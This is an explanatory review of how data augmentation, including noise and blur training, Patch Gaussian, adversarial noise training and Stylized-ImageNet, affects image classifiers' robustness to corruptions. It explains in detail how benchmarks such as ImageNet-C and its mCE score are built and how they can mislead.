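# Data augmentation for robustness to image corruptions and distribution shift

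## Image corruptions, distribution shift and how robustness is measured

An image classifier sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes, such as goldfish, lighthouse or fire engine. Modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples. Researchers then test them on pictures that were not among those examples. The best-known dataset for both training and testing is ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and about 1.2 million training images. By the late 2010s, networks did well on ordinary ImageNet test photographs but made far more mistakes when the same photographs were noisy, blurred or heavily compressed, often on pictures that a person would still recognize at a glance. One of the main remedies researchers tried was data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the training images that keep their labels. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026), a paper on corruption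 robustness, still describes it as a dominant direction in the field.

An ordinary test draws its images from the training distribution, so they come from the same process as the training images, with the same kinds of cameras, subjects and light. Images in actual use often don't. Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. Images from a different distribution are called out-of-distribution, always relative to a particular training set. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) mentions clinics in Thailand, where classifiers tuned in the laboratory to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, did worse in the field. Some shifts are in what the pictures show; for example, a French storefront looks different from a Mexican one. Others are in how the pictures came out. These include corruptions,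 which are low-level degradations such as noise, blur, fog or JPEG compression that leave the subject recognizable.

### From worst-case perturbations to corruptions

For most of the 2010s, "robustness" in this field usually meant something narrower. An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image, often too small to notice, that someone has computed to make one particular network fail. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, set the two problems side by side. Let *f* be the classifier, *x* an image with label *y*, and 𝒟 the distribution of ordinary test images. Adversarial robustness is the accuracy that survives the worst perturbation δ within a small budget *b*:

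$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b}\ \mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big(f(x+\delta)=y\big)$$

Corruption robustness is the average accuracy over a set *C* of corruptions, none of which anybody has tailored to the network:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\Big[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\Big]$$

Part of the push to measure average-case robustness came from researchers working on adversarial examples. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) criticised papers on defences for mostly studying toy games with no link to a specific security concern. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) presented evidence that adversarial errors and errors on randomly corrupted images are two manifestations of one phenomenon, and proposed that researchers also measure the errors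 of new defences in noise. By then, Gilmer and Hendrycks were arguing that robustness had to mean more than resistance to tiny worst-case changes. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) cites them for the view that data shift greatly affects the reliability of real-world systems.

A system can fail in bad weather even when no one is attacking it. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) give the examples of an autonomous car in hail or a sandstorm, or with a few defective pixels in its sensor. They argue that in many applications such corruptions matter more than artificially designed perturbations. The failures can also be hard to notice, because networks tend to be overconfident in their predictions. Hendrycks and colleagues point out in the AugMix paper that a mismatch between training and test data makes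 this overconfidence much worse.

### ImageNet-C

To measure the problem, Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C. They took the ImageNet validation images, which serve as the usual test set, and applied 15 corruptions to them by algorithm. The corruptions fall into four groups:

- **Noise:** Gaussian noise, as in low light; shot noise, which comes from the discrete nature of light; and impulse noise, a colour version of salt-and-pepper specks that bit errors can cause.
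- **Blur:** defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom.
- **Weather:** snow, frost on the lens, fog and changes of brightness.
- **Digital:** changes of contrast, elastic stretching of small regions, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Each corruption is applied at five severities, from barely visible to nearly destroying the image, which makes 75 test conditions. Where possible, the corruption also varies between images at the same severity, so each foggy image has different fog.

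Hendrycks and Dietterich made CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C in the same way from the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 test sets. Each test set has 10,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels, with ten classes in CIFAR-10 and a hundred in CIFAR-100. Hendrycks and Dietterich also supplied four extra corruptions, one per group, for tuning methods without using the test set. These are speckle noise (stronger where the pixel is brighter), Gaussian blur, spatter (rain or mud on the lens) and saturate (colours made stronger or weaker).

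The ImageNet-C images are lightly compressed JPEGs, so an image with added Gaussian noise also has some compression damage. Lopes, Yin and colleagues (2019) objected in *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation* that the compression alters the corruptions. They reported results both on the released files and on a 12-corruption version without the extra compression.

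### Mean corruption error

The benchmark's headline score is not a plain error rate. Some corruptions are harder than others, and fog hides an object more than a change of brightness does, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide each result by the errors of a fixed reference network, AlexNet, which dates from 2012. Write $E^f_{s,c}$ for the share of images that classifier *f* gets wrong under corruption *c* at severity *s*. The corruption error is

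$$CE^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

and the mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 corruption errors, in percent. Lower is better. AlexNet scores 100 by construction, and a network can do worse than that. Hendrycks and colleagues, in the 2020 paper, tested a ResNet-50 (a widely used 50-layer network) that had trained against adversarial perturbations. It scored 94.0 overall and 118 on fog, with an error of 46.2% on clean images, against 76.7, 66 and 23.9% for the same architecture with ordinary training. Whatever the theoretical link between the two kinds of error, this form of adversarial training was a poor route to corruption robustness on ImageNet.

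The table shows how the score is calculated for the standard ResNet-50 in the AugMix paper. The AlexNet errors come from Hendrycks and Dietterich, and the corruption errors come from the AugMix paper. The last column is the product of the two, rounded.

| Group | Corruption | AlexNet error (%) | ResNet-50 corruption error | Implied ResNet-50 error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian | 88.6 | 79 | 70 |
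| | Shot | 89.4 | 80 | 72 |
| | Impulse | 92.3 | 82 | 76 |
| Blur | Defocus | 82.0 | 82 | 67 |
| | Glass | 82.6 | 90 | 74 |
| | Motion | 78.6 | 84 | 66 |
| | Zoom | 79.8 | 80 | 64 |
| Weather | Snow | 86.7 | 86 | 75 |
| | Frost | 82.7 | 81 | 67 |
| | Fog | 81.9 | 75 | 61 |
| | Brightness | 56.5 | 65 | 37 |
| Digital | Contrast | 85.3 | 79 | 67 |
| | Elastic | 64.6 | 91 | 59 |
| | Pixelate | 71.8 | 77 | 55 |
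| | JPEG | 60.7 | 80 | 49 |
| **Mean** | | **78.9** | **80.7** | **64** |

The 15 corruption errors sum to 1,211, for an average of 80.7. The paper reports 80.6, and rounding the entries to whole numbers could explain the difference.

The mean of the last column is the average corruption error, the share of corrupted images that the network gets wrong. It is about 64%, while the same network's mCE on the same images is about 81, so the two measures can't be compared directly. Both appear in the same papers. In the introduction to the AugMix paper, Hendrycks and colleagues write that the error of modern models rises from 22% on ordinary images to 64% on ImageNet-C, which are both plain error rates. The same paper reports an mCE of 68.4 for AugMix, and a reader who compared that with the 64% would wrongly conclude that the network without AugMix was better. For CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, the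 paper reports average error without dividing by AlexNet's error.

No single factor converts one measure into the other, because the division changes how much each corruption counts. A ten-point drop in plain error lowers the corruption error by almost 18 points on brightness but only about 11 on impulse noise.

Neither number separates robustness from general accuracy, because a network that makes fewer errors overall will also make fewer on corrupted images. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore define a relative mCE, which subtracts each network's clean error before dividing. In their tests, a ResNet-50 had an mCE of 76.7, far better than AlexNet's, but a relative mCE of 105.0. Corruption lowered AlexNet's accuracy by about 35 points on average and ResNet-50's by about 37. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that corruption robustness in itself had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet.

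Two mCE scores are reported for an ordinary ResNet-50, 76.7 and 80.6, although both networks have a clean error of 23.9%. Their corruption errors are nearly the same on noise but differ on other corruptions, such as fog (66 and 75) and snow (78 and 86). Hendrycks and colleagues attribute their own score of 80.6 to "a different codebase", but do not say which difference in training caused it. Lopes and colleagues had a third baseline, at 75.3. They also used the label "mCE" for scores on their uncompressed version of the benchmark, where they divided by their own baseline's errors instead of AlexNet's, so the same network appears in their results as both 0.753 and 1.00.

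Such differences are as large as some of the gains that papers on augmentation report. AugMix scored 68.4 in its own paper and 65.3 in the 2020 one, but its improvement over the baseline in the same paper was similar, at 12.2 and 11.4 points. Taking the baseline from one paper and the AugMix score from the other would give an improvement of 15.3 or 8.3 points. The architecture also has to stay fixed. Hendrycks and Dietterich reduced mCE from 76.7 to 68.2 just by replacing ResNet-50 with ResNeXt-50, a related design, without training on any distorted images. An augmentation method is therefore better judged by how much it changes mCE from a baseline with the same architecture and, apart from the augmentation, the same training recipe than by its mCE alone.

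### Data augmentation and the rule against training on the test

The oldest augmentations for photographs are flips and crops. A goldfish is still a goldfish when it is mirrored or slightly off centre, so the training program can flip and crop each image at random and keep its label. The network then trains on more varied images than the data set contains, and learns invariances that would be awkward to build into its architecture. Nearly every network in this literature, including the baselines, is trained with flips and crops.

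Among later methods, Cutout covers a random square of the image with a constant colour, CutMix fills the square with a piece of another image, and Mixup blends two whole images and their labels. AutoAugment searches for a good policy built from many simple operations, such as rotating an image or posterizing it (reducing the number of colour levels). With any of these methods, an edit that is too strong can make the label wrong. In an example from the AugMix paper, swapping an image's colours makes a bird look like a different species.

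Most of these methods aimed to lower error on clean images, which does not automatically make a model robust. In the AugMix paper, Hendrycks and colleagues trained four architectures with each method. Averaged over the four, Cutout reduced clean CIFAR-10 error from 5.4% to 4.9% but slightly raised CIFAR-10-C error, from 29.0% to 30.2%. CutMix had much the same effect. Mixup, however, lowered CIFAR-10-C error to 23.5%.

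Training a network on the corruptions used to test it, for example by adding fog to the training images because it fails in fog, defeats the purpose of the test. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, call this a trivial adaptation to the test distribution. ImageNet-C covers only a sample of the ways an image can be corrupted, and its score is informative about the others only if the network has not trained on that sample. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore specify that the corruptions are for testing only. They discourage training on them, ask researchers who do so to say so clearly, and warn that fitting them directly would lead researchers to overestimate a model's robustness. They still allow training with flips, crops and "other distortions (e.g., uniform noise)".

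The rule against training on test corruptions is harder to apply to edits that only resemble them. A network trained on ImageNet-C's own Gaussian noise has clearly trained on a test corruption, but the same kind of edit at another setting is a less clear case. Uniform noise, for example, draws its random values from a flat range instead of a bell curve, but looks much the same. The AugMix paper tested a rival method that adds patches of Gaussian noise, and substituted uniform noise because the Gaussian kind is in the test set. This satisfies the wording of the rule, but the network still trains on noisy pictures, and three of the 15 test corruptions are noise. Speckle noise, one of the four validation corruptions, shows how much training on a similar corruption can help. In the 2020 results of Hendrycks and colleagues, training on it cut the mCE of a ResNet-50 from 76.7 to 68.3, and by simple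 arithmetic the three noise corruptions account for roughly 70% of that drop. The rest is a real gain on blur, weather and digital corruptions, but it is much smaller than the full drop. For this reason, Lopes and colleagues and Rusak and colleagues, who both trained on noise, reported separate scores without the noise corruptions.

Leaving out a family of corruptions works as long as one can tell which family an augmentation belongs to. This is hardest when an augmentation of a different kind happens to look like a test corruption. AugMix removed contrast, colour, brightness, sharpness and Cutout from its list of operations, and used no noise or blur, to keep its operations disjoint from the test corruptions. Lopes and colleagues pruned AutoAugment in a similar way but acknowledged that the process was imperfect, since some of the many remaining operations could still correlate with corruptions.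 Mintun and colleagues later gave the example of overlaying several sideways-shifted copies of a picture, which produces something like motion blur without any blur operation. The lists of augmentations and test corruptions can therefore have no overlap even though the network has in effect already seen blurred pictures.

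## Training on noise and blur, 2016–2020

The most direct way to prepare a network for blurred images is to include some in its training data. Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich (2016), in *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks*, tried this on VGG-16, a 16-layer network already trained on ImageNet photographs, most of them sharp. They simulated three kinds of blur: defocus, which spreads each point into a disk; linear motion, which smears it along a straight line; and camera shake, which smears it along a random curved path. They then fine-tuned the network by training it for three more passes through the data on a mixture of sharp and blurred images.

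The table gives some of their results as top-5 accuracy, the percentage of images for which the right class is among the network's five best guesses. Each column after the first corresponds to a different set of fine-tuning images.

| Test images | No fine-tuning | Sharp and defocus, radius 2 to 8 | Sharp and camera shake | Defocus of radius 8 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 90.9 | 90.6 | 90.6 | 16.1 |
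| Defocus, radius 8 | 61.0 | 87.0 | 82.4 | 88.4 |
| Camera shake | 69.0 | 80.8 | 88.8 | 60.5 |
| Linear motion, length 8 | 83.3 | 80.7 | 88.5 | 28.0 |

Training on defocus raised accuracy on the strongest defocus from 61.0% to 87.0% and lowered accuracy on sharp images by only 0.3 points. Deblurring each image first worked about as well, but the deblurring method had to be given the exact blur and took roughly four minutes per image. The blurred images therefore still held most of the information the network needed, and the network had done poorly on them because it had not been trained on blurred examples.

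Some of the benefit carried over to other blurs. Training on defocus helped with camera shake, and training on camera shake helped with both defocus and linear motion. But training on defocus made the network slightly worse on linear motion, probably, as Vasiljevic and colleagues suggest, because defocus removes fine detail in every direction and linear motion removes it in only one. The benefit also depended on the strength of the blur. Fine-tuning on sharp images and defocus of radius 4 raised accuracy at radius 8 only from 61.0% to 66.9%. In the extreme case, shown in the last column of the table, a network fine-tuned only on heavy defocus could hardly classify sharp photographs any more.

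### Specialised networks and human observers

In *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, Dodge and Karam (2017) compared how well people and three ImageNet networks could tell ten dog breeds apart under Gaussian noise or blur. They recruited 15 people online and excluded one who scored only 8% on undistorted pictures. Participants saw each picture first at its strongest distortion and saw a weaker version only after a wrong answer, so that they couldn't recognize a distorted picture from memory of a clear one. The networks went through the same procedure. People and networks did about equally well on clean pictures, but the networks did far worse on distorted ones. Fine-tuning the networks on noise or on blur narrowed the gap but didn't close it, even when the test used the same kind of distortion.

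Dodge and Karam had only 250 photographs for fine-tuning, 25 per breed. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) used far more data in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* and got a different result. They took about a fifth of ImageNet and grouped it into 16 everyday categories such as dog, car and chair. In a laboratory, they tested people on twelve kinds of distortion over 82,880 trials, showing each picture for a fifth of a second. They also trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch, each on one distortion. Each network beat the human observers by a large margin on the distortion it was trained on.

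The training sometimes helped a little on other distortions and sometimes did harm. The most surprising failure involved two kinds of noise that look much alike to people. Uniform noise shifts every pixel by a random amount from a flat range, while salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white. A network trained on one scored close to chance (6.25% with 16 categories) on the other. Geirhos and colleagues also mixed uniform noise with a second distortion in training. This raised some scores, but these networks also trained for twice as long, which may explain much of the improvement.

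### Training on all corruptions but one

Geirhos and colleagues next trained networks on many distortions instead of one, and tested them on a noise left out of training, doing this for each of their two noises. A single network reached high accuracy on all eight distortions it was trained on, but scored only 11 to 14% on the noise left out. A network trained on that noise scored above 70%.

Mu and Gilmer (2019), in *MNIST-C*, ran the experiment on a larger scale with MNIST, a dataset of small black-and-white images of handwritten digits. They fine-tuned a small network on 30 of 31 corruptions at a time and tested it on the remaining one. Average accuracy on the left-out corruption rose from 90.4% to 91.7%. When they fine-tuned on all 31, average accuracy reached 98.0%.

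The small average gain combines large gains and losses on individual corruptions. Mu and Gilmer chose 15 of the 31 corruptions for their published benchmark, MNIST-C. Training on the 30 corruptions other than the one being tested raised accuracy from 56.3% to 87.4% on digits shifted to one side. It lowered accuracy from 91.5% to 75.4% on digits crossed by a stripe of inverted pixels, and from 96.0% to 85.4% on rescaled digits. Average accuracy on the 14 MNIST-C corruptions other than the shift works out to 92.5%, down from 93.1%.

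The same design gave a much better result on CIFAR-10-C. Yin, Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, tested 13 left-out corruptions, and accuracy rose on 12 of them, for instance from 67.7% to 93.4% on shot noise. They trained on the other corruptions at the severity they would test, which made the test easier. Leaving a corruption out is also a demanding test only if no similar one remains in training, and CIFAR-10-C contains near-duplicates. With shot noise left out, the network still trained on speckle noise and impulse noise. The gain could be small for a corruption with no near-duplicate, such as fog, where accuracy rose only from 90.0% to 90.6%.

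### Noise and adversarial examples

Gaussian noise received more study than other distortions, partly because of its connection with adversarial examples. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues worked out this connection for a linear classifier, whose boundary between right and wrong answers is a flat plane in the space of all possible images. Take a clean image that the classifier gets right, and add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every pixel value. If the classifier gets a share μ of the noisy copies wrong, the distance *d* from the clean image to the nearest error is

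$$d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, *d* is about 0.23. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so a typical noisy copy is much further away, at σ√3072 or about 5.54. An error rate of only 1% at that distance thus implies an error more than 20 times closer. Random noise almost never finds this nearby error, because in a space of so many dimensions hardly any random direction points straight at the boundary. An attacker who computes the direction can find it.

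Neural networks are not linear, so Ford, Gilmer and colleagues checked the prediction on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they measured the noise level that produced a 1% error rate, then used a standard attack to search for the closest error. Most images lay near the predicted line. They also applied a theorem that holds for any classifier. If a share μ of the noisy copies is misclassified, and μ is below one half, then at least half of all noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. So if a classifier makes errors in noise, small adversarial perturbations of noisy images must also exist.

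On CIFAR-10, training on noise gave moderate protection against adversarial attacks, and adversarial training reduced errors on noisy images. Several published defences that had turned out not to work against attacks also did not improve accuracy on noisy images, so testing on noise is a simple way to check a claimed defence.

Neither adversarial training nor training with Gaussian noise protected against every corruption. On the most severe contrast corruption of CIFAR-10-C, adversarial training lowered accuracy from 85.7% to 55.3%. When Ford, Gilmer and colleagues trained an Inception v3 network on ImageNet with Gaussian noise, accuracy rose from 40.3% to 67.5% on Gaussian noise but fell from 60.0% to 54.0% on fog and from 45.2% to 39.0% on contrast.

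The same network improved from 38.0% to 66.4% on impulse noise, a colour version of salt-and-pepper noise that it had never trained on. This is hard to reconcile with the near-chance scores of Geirhos and colleagues. They turned images grey and cut the contrast to 30% before adding noise, and they used other kinds and strengths of noise, so the comparison cannot show which difference mattered. Hendrycks and Dietterich had earlier tested stability training, which penalizes a network when its prediction for a noisy image differs from its prediction for the clean one, and found no gain even on noises the network had not trained on. Noise training can evidently transfer to other noise, but it does not always do so.

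Even slight JPEG compression could undo the gain from training on noise. On the most severe Gaussian noise, the noise-trained Inception network was 57% accurate when Ford, Gilmer and colleagues applied the corruption directly, but 10% accurate on the released ImageNet-C files. The files differ only in some additional JPEG compression, which a person can hardly see.

### Fourier sensitivity maps

Yin and colleagues set out to explain why noise training helps on some corruptions and hurts on others. Their explanation uses the Fourier transform, which represents an image as a sum of waves, or patterns of regular stripes. Low-frequency waves have wide stripes and carry the broad areas of light and dark, while high-frequency waves have narrow stripes and carry fine detail and sharp edges.

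To find out which waves upset a network, Yin and colleagues added them to the test images one at a time. Let *U*<sub>i,j</sub> be the image of a single wave, scaled to length 1, where *i* and *j* fix the width and direction of its stripes. For each test image *X* they made

$$\widetilde{X}_{i,j}=X+r\,v\,U_{i,j}$$

Here *v* is the strength of the disturbance, the same for every wave, and *r* is +1 or −1 at random. They did this separately for each colour channel, measured the network's error rate over many images, and plotted it as the colour of point (*i*, *j*) on a chart. This chart, a Fourier sensitivity map (they call it a Fourier heat map), has low frequencies at the centre and high frequencies towards the edges. Later researchers used such waves as a training augmentation.

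The maps of ordinarily trained networks showed high error almost everywhere outside a small area at the centre. Noise training greatly lowered the error at high frequencies, but the area of low error at the very centre shrank. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, Yin and colleagues added noise containing only the lowest frequencies, and the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the noise-trained one.

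They explain this by the information a network can use. They trained and tested ImageNet networks on heavily filtered images, and accuracy stayed above 30% when only blobs of colour remained and reached 50% when only fine detail nearly invisible to people remained. An ordinary network can use both kinds of information. Gaussian noise has the same energy at all frequencies, while photographs have most of theirs at low ones, so noise first obscures the fine detail, which is at high frequencies. A network trained on noisy pictures learns to depend less on this detail and more on the broad pattern. That should help against noise and against blur, which also damages fine detail. It should hurt against fog and loss of contrast, which mostly change the low frequencies the network now depends on.

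This can be checked against their ImageNet results for ResNet-50. The table gives percent accuracy on the 12 corruptions they tested, without the extra JPEG compression. The low-pass network was trained without added noise, and a filter in front of it removed high frequencies from every image. The average over the nine non-noise corruptions is calculated from the individual entries.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Gaussian noise | Low-pass filter | AutoAugment |
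|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.2 | 74.3 | 70.8 | 77.3 |
| Gaussian noise | 44.9 | 69.6 | 49.0 | 58.0 |
| Shot noise | 42.9 | 68.2 | 48.9 | 58.5 |
| Impulse noise | 42.1 | 67.9 | 47.4 | 58.3 |
| Defocus blur | 50.2 | 52.9 | 58.0 | 54.1 |
| Glass blur | 41.9 | 52.2 | 60.0 | 50.7 |
| Zoom blur | 36.6 | 36.5 | 41.8 | 34.0 |
| Fog | 57.2 | 47.4 | 40.3 | 65.3 |
| Brightness | 69.8 | 66.9 | 62.1 | 74.1 |
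| Contrast | 44.5 | 35.8 | 34.7 | 56.6 |
| Elastic | 56.4 | 60.0 | 62.1 | 58.5 |
| Pixelate | 58.3 | 61.7 | 67.9 | 68.1 |
| JPEG | 66.3 | 70.0 | 56.9 | 68.9 |
| **All 12** | **50.9** | **57.4** | **52.4** | **58.8** |
| **Nine without noise** | **53.5** | **53.7** | **53.8** | **58.9** |

The low-pass filter is good evidence for the frequency account, because it produced the same pattern of gains and losses on noise, blur, fog and contrast without any noise in training. A filter that removed low frequencies raised accuracy to 64.6% on fog and 49.1% on contrast, but lowered it on noise. The blur results fit the theory less well. Noise training improved accuracy a lot on glass blur, a little on defocus blur and not at all on zoom blur, and it lowered accuracy on motion blur in CIFAR-10-C.

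The last row is more useful for judging noise training as a method. Noise training raised average accuracy by 6.5 points, but almost all of this gain came from the three noise corruptions. The average gain on the other nine was about 0.3 points, because losses on fog, contrast and brightness nearly cancelled the gains on the rest.

Noise training can raise average accuracy while making a network worse on some corruptions. On CIFAR-10-C, it raised average accuracy from 77% to 83% but nearly tripled the error on fog, from 10% to 28%. Mean corruption error (mCE) can show such harm more plainly because it divides the error on each corruption by a baseline network's error, which gives a large weight to an increase like the one on fog. When Yin and colleagues used the ordinary network as the baseline, with a score of 100, the noise-trained network scored 98, scarcely an improvement.

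Training on noise with the same frequencies as a corruption does not always protect against that corruption. Yin and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on random noise that matched the strength of the fog corruption at each frequency, which is concentrated at low frequencies. The network became more robust to single low-frequency waves, as expected, but its accuracy on fog fell, from 74.3% to 46.3% at the highest severity. They suggest that a network can learn to do without fine detail but not without low frequencies, which carry most of a photograph's content. Frequency therefore predicts the effects of noise training fairly well, but it is not a sufficient basis for choosing augmentations.

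In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) measured sensitivity without adding waves to images. They used a network's gradients, which show how its output responds to tiny changes in the input. They found that the frequencies a network is most sensitive to depend on the dataset, training method and architecture. They also used the measure as a training penalty to shift a network's sensitivity, and reported better accuracy on robustness tests.

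AutoAugment avoided most of the trade-off, even after Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast operations. It gained less than noise training on the noise corruptions but added 5.4 points on the other nine corruptions. Cubuk and colleagues had designed it for clean accuracy, without tuning it to the corruptions. Yin and colleagues took this as a reason to train on more varied edits, but they noted that AutoAugment also made models less robust at some frequencies and urged researchers to look for the new weaknesses that each augmentation creates.

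### Patch Gaussian

Noise over the whole image also costs clean accuracy, nearly 2 points for ResNet-50 in the table above. Lopes and colleagues tried to avoid this cost by adding noise to only part of each image. Their method, Patch Gaussian, works as follows:

1. Pick a random point in the image and centre a square on it.
2. Draw a noise level σ at random between zero and a chosen maximum.
3. Add Gaussian noise of that level to each pixel inside the square, and clip the results to the valid range.

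If the square of noise covers the whole image, the method is the same as ordinary noise training. A small square of very strong noise destroys whatever lies inside it, much as Cutout does. Between these extremes, the network has to cope with noise in one area but can still use fine detail in the rest of the image. In a Fourier analysis, Lopes and colleagues found that networks trained this way became less sensitive to high-frequency noise while still using high-frequency information.

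Lopes and colleagues needed to choose the size of the square and the maximum noise level without using the ImageNet-C score. From the settings that kept clean accuracy above a minimum, they took those most robust to Gaussian noise at six levels. They argued that this prevents overfitting to the benchmark. It keeps fog or blur from influencing the choice, but it favours settings that do well on the three noise corruptions, which make up a fifth of the benchmark.

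These are their results for ResNet-50, with and without the noise corruptions. The reference network differs between the released files and the uncompressed images, so results can only be compared within a column.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | mCE, released files | Same, without noise | mCE, uncompressed | Same, without noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips and crops only | 76.4 | 75.3 | 76.3 | 100 | 100 |
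| Cutout | 76.2 | 75.8 | 76.6 | 100.7 | 100.5 |
| Gaussian noise | 75.6 | 73.9 | 75.4 | 89.8 | 99.1 |
| Patch Gaussian | 76.0 | 71.4 | 73.6 | 87.2 | 96.9 |

On uncompressed images, Patch Gaussian lowered the score by 12.8 points, but by only 3.1 when the noise corruptions were excluded. Adding Gaussian noise to the whole image lowered it by just 0.9 points with those corruptions excluded. On the released, compressed files, Patch Gaussian lowered the score by 3.9 points overall and by 2.7 without the noise corruptions. The drop from 57% to 10% that Ford, Gilmer and colleagues measured on compressed noise may explain why the noise corruptions contributed so much less on the released files.

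The rest of the gain is real but modest, and it was larger in other set-ups. With the deeper ResNet-200, Patch Gaussian lowered the non-noise score on the released files from 68.6 to 63.4. On CIFAR-10-C, with a Wide ResNet, it lowered the non-noise score from a baseline of 100 to 85.8, compared with 99.5 for ordinary noise training. The paper's title describes robustness without a loss of accuracy. This held on CIFAR-10, where clean accuracy rose from 96.2% to 96.6%, and for ResNet-200, but ResNet-50 lost 0.4 points.

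AutoAugment again did better than Patch Gaussian on corruptions other than noise. A ResNet-50 trained with AutoAugment scored 69.7 on the released files without the noise corruptions, compared with 73.6 for Patch Gaussian (lower is better), although the AutoAugment model trained for twice as long. Adding Patch Gaussian to AutoAugment improved the score to 68.2.

### Tuned noise and adversarial noise training

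Rusak and colleagues returned to adding noise to the whole image and argued that earlier work had underrated it. They found that simple, properly tuned training with Gaussian and speckle noise matched the best previous ResNet-50 results on ImageNet-C and also did well on MNIST-C.

Rusak and colleagues then replaced the fixed noise with adversarial noise training (ANT). Ordinary adversarial training computes a separate perturbation for each image. ANT instead solves a min-max problem in which it searches for the distribution of random noise that maximizes the classifier's loss, and trains the classifier on samples from that distribution to minimize this worst-case loss. The noise must be uncorrelated between pixels. ANT improved on training with tuned Gaussian and speckle noise, and combining it with earlier methods gave a further gain.

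They describe the result as surprisingly good generalization to unseen corruptions. But both training noises overlap with ImageNet-C's noise group, so the separate scores that exclude that group are the fairer test of this claim.

Because ANT's noise must be uncorrelated, its noise generator cannot produce the broad, smooth changes of fog. Noise that is independent from pixel to pixel and equally strong everywhere has a flat spectrum, whatever the distribution of its values. If Yin and colleagues are right, ANT should therefore help least with fog and contrast. In 2021 Mintun and colleagues tested both ANT and Patch Gaussian on corruptions chosen to be unlike those of ImageNet-C.

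## Style transfer and texture bias, from 2018

Training on noise made networks less dependent on fine detail, but its gains and losses on other corruptions nearly cancelled out. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) proposed a different reason for the fragility of convolutional neural networks (CNNs), the kind of image network used in the experiments described so far. CNNs were usually thought to combine edges into parts and parts into whole shapes, but some findings did not fit this account. CNNs could still classify images with a scrambled layout, and they did badly on sketches, which keep an object's outlines but not its surface texture.

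Geirhos and colleagues suspected that CNNs rely mostly on texture, such as fur or skin. Noise, rain and snow easily distort texture but leave an object's shape fairly stable. If that is why corruptions reduce accuracy so much, a network that relies on shape should be more robust.

### The cue-conflict test

To find out whether a network uses shape or texture, Geirhos and colleagues made images in which the two belong to different classes, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. They used style transfer, which keeps the layout of one image and gives it the surface appearance of another. The shapes came from 160 photographs of objects on a white background. The textures came from 48 images, which were close-ups or, for man-made objects such as bottles, pictures of many copies side by side. All four CNNs in the experiment classified every source image correctly.

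The test has 1,280 combined images in 16 categories, 80 of which have the same category for shape and texture and do not count. Let $n_s$ be the number of images that a network (or a person) assigns to the shape's category, and $n_t$ the number assigned to the texture's category. Then

$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{n_s}{n_s+n_t}$$

Answers that match neither category drop out. A network with a shape bias below 50% has a texture bias.

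An ordinary ResNet-50 classified the cat with elephant skin as an Indian elephant. Its shape bias was 22.1%, and the other three networks ranged from 17.2% (VGG-16) to 42.9% (AlexNet). Ten people whose instructions mentioned neither shape nor texture had a shape bias of 95.9%. Another ten were told to answer by texture, but even they often chose the shape.

### Stylized-ImageNet

Geirhos and colleagues then made a training set in which texture is no help. Stylized-ImageNet contains every ImageNet photograph once, each repainted in the manner of a randomly chosen painting. The method, called AdaIN, works as follows:

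1. Pick one of 79,434 paintings at random, and run the photograph and the painting through a trained network. The network turns each image into a stack of feature maps, which are grids of numbers that record where a certain pattern occurs and how strongly.
2. Rescale each of the photograph's feature maps to the mean and standard deviation of the painting's map for the same pattern.
3. Turn the altered maps back into an image with a second network.

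Suppose one of the photograph's feature maps has mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, and the painting's map for the same pattern has mean $m'$ and standard deviation $s'$. Step 2 replaces each value $x$ in the photograph's map with

$$m'+\frac{s'}{s}\,(x-m)$$

The mean and standard deviation describe how much of a pattern the image contains overall, and replacing them changes the colours, brushwork and surface patterns. The high and low values within the map stay in the same places, so the outlines and the arrangement of large parts mostly survive. Because the choice of painting is unrelated to the label, a network can no longer learn to recognise a lemur by the texture of its fur.

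Geirhos and colleagues tested whether local features are enough to classify Stylized-ImageNet. They used BagNets, which classify images from small patches and so cannot use overall shape. With patches of 9 by 9 pixels, a BagNet reached 70.0% top-5 accuracy on ordinary ImageNet but only 10.0% when trained and tested on Stylized-ImageNet. The accuracy of a ResNet-50, which can combine information from the whole image, fell only from 92.9% to 79.0%. Small patches are therefore enough to classify most ordinary ImageNet images but not most stylized ones.

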